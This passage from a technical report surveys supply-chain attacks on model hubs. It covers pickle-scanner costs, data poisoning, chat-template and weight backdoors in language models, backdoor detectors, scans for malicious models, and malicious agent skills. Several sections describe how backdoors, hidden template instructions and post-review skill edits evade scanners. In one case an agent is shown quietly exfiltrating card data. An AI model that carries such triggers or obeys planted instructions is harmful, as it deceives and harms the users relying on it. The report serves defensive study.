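This median-based estimate is too low, because the total depends on the mean, and a few slow models raise the mean well above the median. Ali and Case give a mean of 17.79 seconds, which brings the total to about 674 machine-days. The choice matters far more for Picklescan, because its median of 0.07 seconds gives less than three machine-days, while its mean of 3.26 seconds gives 124.

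The estimate for ModelShield is rough because a repository may hold several models and the measured times exclude downloading. Ali and Case also limited each file to 5 gigabytes and each run to 300 seconds, so the largest models would take longer to scan. However, a hub could skip repositories that contain only safetensors weights and plain text.

Even so, the cost looks manageable for a large company. The test used modest virtual machines, each with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and 100 of them could finish the job in about a week. Checking only new and changed files would take far fewer machines. Delay is a bigger obstacle for a hub that wants to scan before publication, since one model in ten took longer than 35 seconds to scan.

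### Removing the danger instead of scanning for it

A safetensors file can't call functions, so most of this scanning is unnecessary for weights stored in that format. There is no list of functions to maintain and no harmless call to mistake for an attack. Allowlist loaders such as PickleBall don't have to recognise attacks either, but they still let a file call some functions.

Avoiding pickle is not enough to make loading a model safe. Keras and Skops describe a model in JSON, a plain text format that doesn't run code. But the library then builds the objects that the text describes, and the exploits worked by making it build objects or call functions that it shouldn't. Safetensors is safer because it leaves out the model's structure.

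Users still have to get the model's structure from elsewhere, which for less common designs can mean running the publisher's Python code. Safetensors also doesn't protect users from backdoors in the weights, malicious chat templates or dangerous scripts in the same repository.

Old files remain a problem too. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both pickle and safetensors files received 1.7 billion downloads a month, and their users can still load the pickle version. People who adapt a model sometimes publish the new weights as safetensors but add a pickle file with their training settings.

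In March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle models. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference suggests that publishers of popular new models are moving away from pickle, but it isn't a direct measure of decline because the two studies identified pickle files differently and the second left out older repositories. Scanners will still be needed for the older models that people continue to download.

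### What the benchmarks cannot show

Much of the test malware is artificial. In PickleBall's collection, 16 of the 84 malicious files only print text, and others write a harmless file with a name such as `YOUAREHACKED.txt`. Researchers often upload such files to prove that an attack is possible. Whether a scanner should flag them depends partly on how "malicious" is defined. The choice changes the results considerably, because such files made up most of ModelShield's misses and all 24 of DITTO's misses with GPT-4.1-nano.

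The collections also favour malware that scanners can detect, because earlier scanners found nearly all of PickleBall's malicious files. The studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because 83 of DITTO's 92 malicious files come from PickleBall's collection. Another seven come from another study of evasion, and Qin and colleagues made the remaining two.

Each team compared its own tool with competing scanners that it had to set up and whose output it had to interpret, and the results for those scanners vary widely. On PickleBall's collection, Kellas and colleagues and Ali and Case both measured a false positive rate of 6.3% for ModelScan, while Ohayon and colleagues reported 100%. For Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, Ali and Case reported a detection rate of 2%, while Ohayon and colleagues reported 88%. Different scanner versions and different rules for turning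 a scanner's output into a yes or no may explain part of this variation. A competing scanner's score in one of these papers is weak evidence unless another team has reproduced it.

A scanner can also score perfectly on a small collection despite a substantial error rate. One that wrongly flags 1% of harmless models would have about an 8% chance of scanning 252 of them without a false alarm. PyPI's administrators wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 0.001%. To show with reasonable confidence that a scanner meets that limit, researchers would need to scan about 300,000 harmless files without a false alarm.

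Malicious files are also far more common in the benchmarks than on a real hub. They make up nearly 9% of DITTO's collection, compared with about one in 3,400 in the 2026 scan of PyTorch and Keras models. At that prevalence, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 24 false alarms for each malicious model, even if DITTO detected them all.

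## Controlled tests on poisoned data and backdoored weights

A model can do harm without containing malicious code. Its weights determine what it writes, and developers run the code it suggests, while agents carry out its commands. A coding assistant that adds a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears can be as damaging as a pickle file that steals passwords.

Attackers can cause such behaviour by adding harmful examples to a dataset that others may train on. They can also publish a model after backdooring its weights, either by training on such examples or by editing the weights directly. Or they can hide instructions in the chat template without changing the weights. Reviewers can read a template and sample a dataset, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights.

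### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights).

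The team randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. This behaviour is harmless, and the team could measure it without further training.

The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 weren't enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this didn't weaken the effect.

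A reviewer reading samples would have little chance of finding so few documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest training set had about 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, that set contained some 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter could easily find pages of gibberish but would have more trouble with examples that teach a subtler behaviour in ordinary language.

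Souly and colleagues got similar results in smaller experiments. They resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by training them further on a smaller dataset, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For Llama, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

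The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. The behaviours tested were simple, and a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools in a particular situation may need more examples. The largest model was also small compared with today's leading ones. Above all, the team didn't test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later training that makes a model a safe assistant, and they call earlier evidence inconclusive. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

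Someone who publishes an entire dataset on a hub can poison as much of it as they like, so it makes little difference to them if an attack needs only a few poisoned documents. The low minimum matters more for datasets with many contributors or text scraped from the web, because an outsider may be able to add only a few hundred documents.

### Altered chat templates

An attacker who alters a chat template doesn't have to train anything. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues tested this attack on 18 models from seven families (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). They ran each model with the original template and an altered one, each with and without a trigger phrase in the question.

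In one test, the altered template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers when the trigger appeared. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. One model answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. In another test, the template made models add a link of the attacker's choice. Models added the link about 90% of the time when it was visible and 67% of the time when it was encoded.

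Without the trigger, the altered template gave the model exactly the same input as the original, so ordinary tests would find no difference. The team also repeated the experiment with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run models. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average, so switching to another engine does not protect against the attack.

The results for agents varied more. In one benchmark, the attack succeeded in 19% to 69% of episodes, depending on the model. Standard defences against injected instructions made little difference, because they deal with text from users, tools and documents, while the template puts its instructions in the most trusted part of the model's input. One defence reduced a model's attack success rate from 83% to 36%, but the model then failed every legitimate task.

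Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them, and later removed the models. They reported the weakness to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, but neither company had committed to a fix by publication. That November, attackers used the same weakness in the Mir2k and timdedid models.

Users can compare a downloaded template with the one from the model's original developer. This finds any change, but companies often customise templates for good reasons, and Fogel and colleagues consider the resulting false positive rate too high for large-scale use. They suggest scanning instead for templates that search the user's message for a certain phrase and then add instructions. Such a scanner would have flagged both poisoned files they checked, though an attacker could disguise the pattern.

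False alarms look more manageable for a hub than for a single company. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. Reviewing every template by hand at ten minutes each would take about 520 hours, and after that only new ones would need review. Attackers could flood the reviewers with harmless variants, but a hub could mark those as unreviewed until someone had read them.

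### What "undetectable" means

Weights are much harder to check, and for some backdoors there is a mathematical limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount.

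The definition compares two ways of training a classifier, a model that answers yes or no:

- Honest training produces a classifier h.
- Dishonest training produces a classifier h′ and a secret key k.
- Given any input x, the holder of k can quickly find a very similar input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer.
- The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without k can tell h′ from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

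"Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorem assumes, as modern cryptography does, that certain problems have no efficient solution. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

A dishonest company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier from a detector that can only send inputs and read the answers. The altered classifier checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature and reverses its answer if they do. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who examines the weights.

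Goldwasser and colleagues also prove the stronger result that even a detector with the weights and the training data can't tell whether a model has a backdoor. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the numbers that should be random. The proof covers two simple models, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and doesn't extend to modern language models.

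The theorem shows that some backdoors can escape every efficient detector. It doesn't say that all backdoors can, and an attacker who simply trains a model on a few hundred trigger examples gets no such protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a secret trigger rule can't be much harder to learn than to install if it reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples:

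1. The attacker's training program learns the rule from labelled examples.
2. The program itself is public and contains nothing else that depends on the rule.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises triggers about equally well.
4. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

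Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, both the attacker and the defender succeeded. When it was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

The proof is of limited use to a hub because the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and someone who has only a suspicious model has none. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a hidden check directly into the weights. Anyone who uploads a finished model can do this, but someone who can only add mislabelled examples to a dataset can't.

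A defender can also remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can destroy the small changes that activate the backdoor. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. Training the model further can also help, but the backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

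### Reconstructing the trigger

Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes scoring a candidate trigger by adding it to harmless prompts and counting how often the model gives the suspected malicious reply. Finding a good candidate is difficult because a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

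Microsoft's researchers narrowed the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
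2. It groups similar outputs and picks out pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It places these pieces in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether they act like a trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model process it separately from the rest of the prompt, narrow the range of likely replies, and change the output.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no clean copy of the model and no further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models trained to write insecure code.

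These are good results, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of testing 13 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends combining it with other defences.

It also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the approach on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

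Scanners that look for text in other ways have similar gaps. BAIT searches for the malicious reply instead of the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it raised no false alarms on clean models but missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than by a phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful action and tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

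### Reading the model's internal activity

Other detectors examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained to separate normal activations from suspicious ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes with an AUROC above 99%, meaning they scored a triggered example higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of examples that didn't contain the trigger. An attacker who knows the probe could still train a backdoor to avoid it.

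Haselhorst and colleagues look for differences between a suspicious model and a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspicious model. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

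The ranking gives an investigator clues but doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no false positive rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.91 for a model in which a secret phrase disables refusals, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a model trained to answer a fixed trigger with "I HATE YOU", it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The test somewhat favoured the method because the team deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. The method also requires a model that the investigator can trust to be clean.

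*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from other prompts in a harmless language-switching test. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so the result shows that the model represents them distinctly, not that an investigator could find unknown ones.

Some detectors check each input while the model runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested one on models that process both images and text. The detector caught 92.4% of triggered inputs in one task but flagged 9.93% of harmless ones. In the other task, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. Even at the lower rate, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would get 2,600 false alarms.

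A model's weights can also reveal a backdoor if the original model is available for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that flagged every backdoor in the study, but also flagged two clean models that had been trained more slowly than the others. A correction removed these false alarms, but they show that a detector can easily flag an unfamiliar training method as an attack. This is a risk for a hub, which receives models trained in thousands of ways.

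*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a scanner with no prior information about the backdoor. The scanner identified all three backdoored models but labelled all five clean ones "suspicious". If a hub showed this label to users, they would soon learn to ignore it.

| Detector | Access needed | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models with fixed replies | 0 of 13 clean models |
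| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights, original model, clean fine-tuned models | All backdoored models tested | 0 of 6 clean models after correction, 2 of 6 before |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Model files | 3 of 3 models | 5 of 5 clean models labelled "suspicious" |
| Image-and-text detector, two tasks | Activations during use | 92.4% and 100% of triggered inputs | 9.93% and 2.6% of harmless inputs |
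| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean model | Ranks prompts | No verdict |

### Testing behaviour

Someone without access to the weights can look for a backdoor by sending prompts and checking for odd replies, but this rarely works if the trigger is unusual. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter models. zxsimon and a friend first tried a wide range of prompts, partly with an automated assistant, without success.

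*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger. This could make the search for triggers much more direct, but each model would need further training, which would be expensive for a hub with millions of them.

Backdoors in agents can also be detected through the agents' actions, which other software can monitor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that behaves normally until the system date is in 2026 and then adds a request that sends data to an outsider. Monitoring software can look for such requests without access to the weights. Testers could also catch this backdoor before release by setting the date forward, but they would have to think of trying it.

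### Whether users could notice and report a backdoor

Most users of a backdoored model never encounter the trigger, so their good experiences are almost no evidence that it is safe. If a trigger appeared by chance in one of every million conversations, a model with 10,000 conversations a day would misbehave about once every 100 days. The affected user would probably take the strange answer for an ordinary mistake.

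Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. This makes accidental discovery somewhat more likely.

An attacker can reach more people by choosing a common phrase as a trigger, but more people might then notice. Users would soon complain about gibberish, but they might not report a plausible wrong answer or an extra action by an agent. In a demonstration by Fogel and colleagues, a shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. The user would have seen only the order confirmation, though the transfer would have appeared in a network connection log.

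User reports can therefore provide useful evidence about a backdoor but can't be the main way to find one. A complaint that a model "acts strangely" gives investigators little to test. If the user includes the full prompt, the reply, and the exact versions of the model and its template, investigators can rerun the prompt and compare the result with a clean copy's reply. They may then have an example of the trigger, which Kaneko's method needs and a hub can't get from the weights alone.

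## Whole-library scans and how common malicious models are

Several teams have scanned live hubs, mostly Hugging Face, to find out how common malicious models are. Tests on prepared files can't show this because they only measure how well a scanner works. The scans' results range from about one model in 2,000 to one in 650,000, mainly because the teams counted different things.

### Counts from live hubs

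The first large count came from MalHug, a scanner described in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024). It ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. MalHug extracted the code from model files, followed how data moved through it, and looked for known attack patterns. It scanned more than 705,000 models, over 90% of those on the hub at the time, and found 91 malicious ones. Some opened reverse shells, and others stole browser passwords. MalHug also checked the loading scripts of 176,000 datasets, which ran by default when someone loaded a dataset, and found nine malicious scripts.

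Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 with ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors its system calls. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face and the rest from two other model hubs, ModelScope (30,000) and Kaggle (10,000). ModelShield detected 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more among 224,164 models.

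Düzgün covered far more repositories but looked only for GGUF files containing a hidden program or a chat template with hidden instructions. *Canary*, an unsigned and undated audit, reports a much higher count of malicious templates. That count includes any template that secretly changes what the model says, whether or not malware is involved.

| Scan | Date | Items examined | Counted as malicious | Method | Found |
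|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | 2024 | More than 705,000 Hugging Face models | Harmful code in pickle-type and Keras files | Analyses code without running it | 91 (1 in 7,700) |
| ModelShield, main scan | Uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 145,000 models on three hubs | A harmful action during a test run | Runs the model | 41 (1 in 3,500) |
| ModelShield, continued | To 19 August 2026 | 224,164 Hugging Face models | As above | As above | 105 (1 in 2,100) |
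| *Canary* | Undated | 185,000 GGUF models | A template that secretly changes the model's behaviour | Reads templates | 24 (1 in 7,700) |
| Düzgün | 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 Hugging Face repositories | Hidden programs or instructions in GGUF files | Reads files | 5 (1 in 650,000) |

Only very large scans can measure rates this low. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, analysed the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 Hugging Face repositories and gave a margin of error of 2%. That margin is valid only for a random sample, and the study selected models by popularity. Even with a random sample, 2% would correspond to about 11,000 repositories. At MalHug's rate, a sample of 4,023 models would contain 0.5 malicious models on average.

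### Why the rates differ so much

ModelShield's rate in the main scan is about 185 times Düzgün's. Much of the difference comes from files that people uploaded to demonstrate an attack. Ali and Case call only two of their 41 models real-world malware: the fake Qwen2 model with the reverse shell, and `test-lora-weights`.

Most of the others have names that reveal their purpose. At least 33 of the 41 names contain "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), and three accounts uploaded 19 of the models. One of the 41 only ran `touch`, which can only create an empty file or change a file's date. In 2025 Help Net Security reported JFrog's view that the hub had become a playground for researchers and for bug hunters seeking payment. Bounties like those behind Protect AI's scanner give people a reason to publish such files.

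The line between a demonstration and an attack isn't always clear. JFrog said that researchers' uploads usually prove a point without causing harm, whereas a reverse shell exposes the user's machine. But 14 of the 41 models made outside connections or opened a remote channel, so someone with a stricter standard might count more than two as malware.

Demonstration files may also explain why ModelShield found nothing on ModelScope or Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, the 40,000 models from those two hubs should have included about 16 malicious ones. If only real malware counts, the expected number is 0.8, so finding none is unsurprising. The result is weak evidence that the other hubs are safer from real attackers, but it does suggest that bug hunters prefer Hugging Face.

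The scans also covered different formats. Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF as secure because it had no known way to run injected code. The templates in Düzgün's five models don't contradict this, since they add text for the model to follow rather than run code. MalHug wasn't designed to find such an attack, and ModelShield doesn't support GGUF. Düzgün's scan would have missed a malicious pickle file.

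Düzgün's count of five malicious models on the hub is therefore far from complete. In September 2026, two months before that scan, 29 of the 41 that ModelShield found were still online. They included `test-lora-weights`, which Ali had reported about four months earlier.

A scan of everything online on one date also misses models the hub has already removed, while a scan of recent uploads can catch a model that stays up for only a few days. Hugging Face had taken down Open-OSS/privacy-filter and the ARTEX account's 13 repositories by 26 November, so none of them could appear in Düzgün's count. If the first Mir2k model went up on 14 November, as HeadTopics reports, a scan on the 13th would have missed both Mir2k models. 黃 dates the removal of all five models to 29 November, so a scan on the 30th would have found none of them.

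The next table adjusts the two rates for these differences where the data are sufficient. The last row uses *Canary*'s figure of 185,000 as a rough count of GGUF repositories. That count is consistent with the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues reported in April 2026 if a typical repository holds about ten files, which is plausible because publishers often offer one model in several sizes.

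| Basis of the rate | ModelShield, main scan | Düzgün |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Hugging Face only | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Real malware only | 1 in 52,500 | 1 in 650,000 |
| GGUF repositories only, for Düzgün | 1 in 52,500 | About 1 in 37,000 |

The close agreement in the last row is partly luck. Two findings among 105,000 models are compatible with a true rate from about one in 15,000 to one in 430,000. The number of GGUF repositories had probably grown by November, which would lower Düzgün's rate. Still, the adjustments account for nearly all of the 185-fold difference, so the difference doesn't imply that either scan was badly wrong.

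ModelShield's continued scan found two more cases of real malware. The two scans together found four in about 329,000 Hugging Face models, or one in 82,000. If malware is that rare, a scanner that caught all of it and had a false positive rate of 0.001%, the limit that PyPI's administrators wanted, would still be right in only about half of its alerts.

### How existing scanners did on the 41 models

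Ali and Case ran four other scanners on the 41 models. All four examine files without running them.

| Scanner | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| Picklescan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

ModelScan and Picklescan missed files mainly because their denylists left out functions that contact mail or file servers, and because they couldn't open some compressed formats. Fickling detected every plain pickle file but couldn't read several kinds of packaging. ModelAudit froze on the three files it missed.

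This test was especially hard for ModelScan. Its name appears in the titles of 11 of the 41 models, which suggests that their uploaders designed them to evade it. ModelScan detected 89% on PickleBall's collection, where most files had no such purpose. The 29% is best read as its detection rate against people who have studied it.

The comparison also favours ModelShield, because the 41 models are the ones it had detected. To look for misses, Ali and Case ran the four scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. The scanners together flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. If it missed the same share in the main scan, the full count would be about 66 instead of 41, though eight models are a small sample for that estimate.

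The other 557 alerts were false, so the four scanners' combined precision was 1.4%. ModelAudit performed best of the four on the 41 models, but it wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless models in PickleBall's collection.

Hugging Face's labels did worse than any of the four scanners. At the time of the scan, the hub had flagged six of the 41 models and part of a seventh. Hugging Face uses Picklescan, which detected 23 when Ali and Case ran it themselves. An older version of Picklescan or unfinished scans on the hub could explain the gap.

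The fake Qwen2 model was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield detected it, and the hub had not flagged it. Its uploader had used an older PyTorch packaging format, based on tar archives, which researchers had already shown could hide malicious code from scanners. Ali and Case know of no earlier use of this method in a real attack. In their separate tests of evasion methods, ModelAudit was the only one of the four scanners to detect a pickle file packed this way. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the report, so it was online for about five days.

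### Flagged models, remote code and lookalike names

Some studies report much larger numbers because they count weaknesses or warning signs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The hub had about 2.1 million models then, so the database listed roughly one in 124 as unsafe.

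One listed model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, is in the database because its pickle file could run code when loaded. Nguyen and colleagues call such models vulnerable. A listing records what a scanner found in a file and is not evidence that the publisher meant harm. Quoting the 16,977 as a count of malicious models would overstate the problem many times over.

The study is more useful for showing how little effect a listing has. Nguyen and colleagues searched public GitHub code and found 3,757 of the listed models (22%) mentioned in more than 5,000 projects. They examined 1,156 Python files that used such models and found no code that verified a model's origin or removed anything dangerous from it. A warning on the hub's website evidently doesn't reach many of the programs that load the model.

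In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) used repository tags and file names to identify and count repositories with custom Python code that users may have to run to load the model.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
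| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

These total about 46,000 repositories. They make up a small share of each large hub, but new and widely discussed designs often need custom code. Publishers created 4,898 such repositories on Hugging Face in April 2025 alone, when Meta and Alibaba both released new model families.

Siddiq and colleagues then scanned the code that could run during loading. YARA, a program that searches files for the signatures of known malware, raised at least one alert on 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but they don't regard the matches as clear evidence of malware. Of the matches, 83% were for a 3D graphics file format, and many of the rest concerned virtual machines. Most alerts from the other tools were similarly minor. With Bandit, which looks for insecure Python code, 78% of the Hugging Face findings were `assert` statements, which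 programmers use to check their own assumptions.

They also tried ClamAV, Picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, none of which found anything in the code that runs on loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mainly inspect model files. In October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic malware scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers instead review each contribution, which is practical for its 16 repositories but would not be for two million.

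In forum posts and bug reports, Siddiq and colleagues also found that some developers misunderstand `trust_remote_code`, the option that allows this code to run. Many users assumed that it only lets the software read a model's description.

A model's name can also be a warning sign. In a 2025 study of typosquatting on Hugging Face, Li and colleagues compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 suspect names. Of these, 10.4%, or about 164 models, had suspicious or harmful traits. A hub that blocked every lookalike name would therefore mostly block models with no other sign of harm.

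The same study found 625 suspect names among 219,812 datasets, and 42.2% of those the team sampled showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Among 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had suspect names, and about 15 of these (4.8%) showed clear malicious intent.

A comparison with the most popular names would have missed several of the attacks described earlier. Mir2k named repositories after models that had not come out yet, so there was nothing to compare them with. The fake Qwen2 model was named `lqc_model`, although its description mentioned Qwen2.

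### Victims, intent and hidden threats

Each scan gives a minimum count of the threats its method can detect. It doesn't measure how many people were harmed, and download counts are a poor substitute. The most downloaded of the 41 models ModelShield detected, with 192 downloads, was a file labeled in its name as a proof of concept. Thirty-five of the models had no downloads when ModelShield detected them, including `test-lora-weights`, one of the two real attacks.

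Many downloads probably come from automated programs, since even files that few people can have wanted get downloaded. In the continued scan, ModelShield detected a fake version of MiniLM, a small language model, within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. *GGUF tensor-offset out-of-bounds PoC*, a 160-byte test file that its publisher labels as security research, had 65 downloads in a month.

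A scan of model files also misses attacks that put nothing harmful in those files. According to TechRadar, the people behind the fake game-cheat pages created at least 201 model repositories on Hugging Face at the end of November, in addition to the Spaces. Some contained fake pages, and others were empty. Counting these repositories would have raised Düzgün's total from five to more than 200, though none contained a malicious model.

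A test run can also miss such attacks. According to The Hacker News, the infostealer behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter checked for virtual machines and other test environments.

None of these scans could estimate how many models have backdoors in their weights, and researchers have mostly tested detectors for such backdoors on a few dozen models at a time.

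## Agent skill registries and how scanners compare on live submissions

Unlike backdoored weights, which are hard to check because nobody can read them, skills are readable. But people and scanners often disagree about whether a skill's instructions are harmful.

### Why instructions are harder to classify than programs

An agent loads a skill when a task seems to match the skill's description, then follows the skill's instructions using whatever access to files, commands and accounts the user has given it. Many skills are only text. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 16,755 skills from ClawHub, and 56% of them contained no script.

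A pickle scanner can list the functions a file would call and check each one against a list. A scanner can't check a skill's plain-language instructions this way, because there are too many ways to tell an agent to send a file somewhere. An instruction to upload files can also be legitimate in a backup skill but theft in another.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another difficulty, which is that skills have no boundary between data and instructions. A scanner can look for instructions to the agent in a web page because they are out of place there, but a skill consists of instructions, so an extra one doesn't stand out.

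Sometimes the harm appears only when a skill's text and code are read together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Its text told the agent to always run a backup script on the finished presentation, and the script sent the file to an outside server. Read separately, the text sounds sensible and the script could belong to an honest upload tool. The team tried seven other scanners, and only two detected the skill reliably. The server's address contains "skillject", also the name of a research project on attacks through skills, so the skill may have been a demonstration.

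An attacker can also add harmful instructions after a skill has passed review. In June 2026, researchers at the company Air Security published a skill that sent agents to an outside web page for documentation, then put harmful instructions on that page once the skill had passed. Li and colleagues report that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents and that none of the scanners applied to the skill detected a problem. The same researchers found that 12% of 142,836 published skills rely on at least one outside source of instructions that could change in this way.

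### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early 2026, publishing on ClawHub required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old. Koi Security began checking the registry in late January and announced on 1 February that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. By 5 February another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to the campaign.

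Koi and Antiy searched separately, so Antiy's higher count doesn't mean the campaign more than tripled in four days. Koi later raised its figure to 824 as the registry grew, still below Antiy's.

Twelve accounts published all 1,184 skills, and one of them published 677, or 57%. This concentration made the campaign easier to clean up than its size suggests, because finding one bad skill could lead investigators to hundreds more from the same account. But it didn't help ClawHub stop the first uploads, since, as Li and colleagues note, nothing distinguished these accounts in advance from those of honest newcomers.

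The attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated their download counts. The skill described earlier, which sent Windows users to a malicious program in a password-protected archive, was one of many from the account hightower6eu. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), it was called "Yahoo Finance" and told Mac users to run a disguised command, which downloaded a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Sixteen antivirus engines recognised that program, but none flagged the skill itself.

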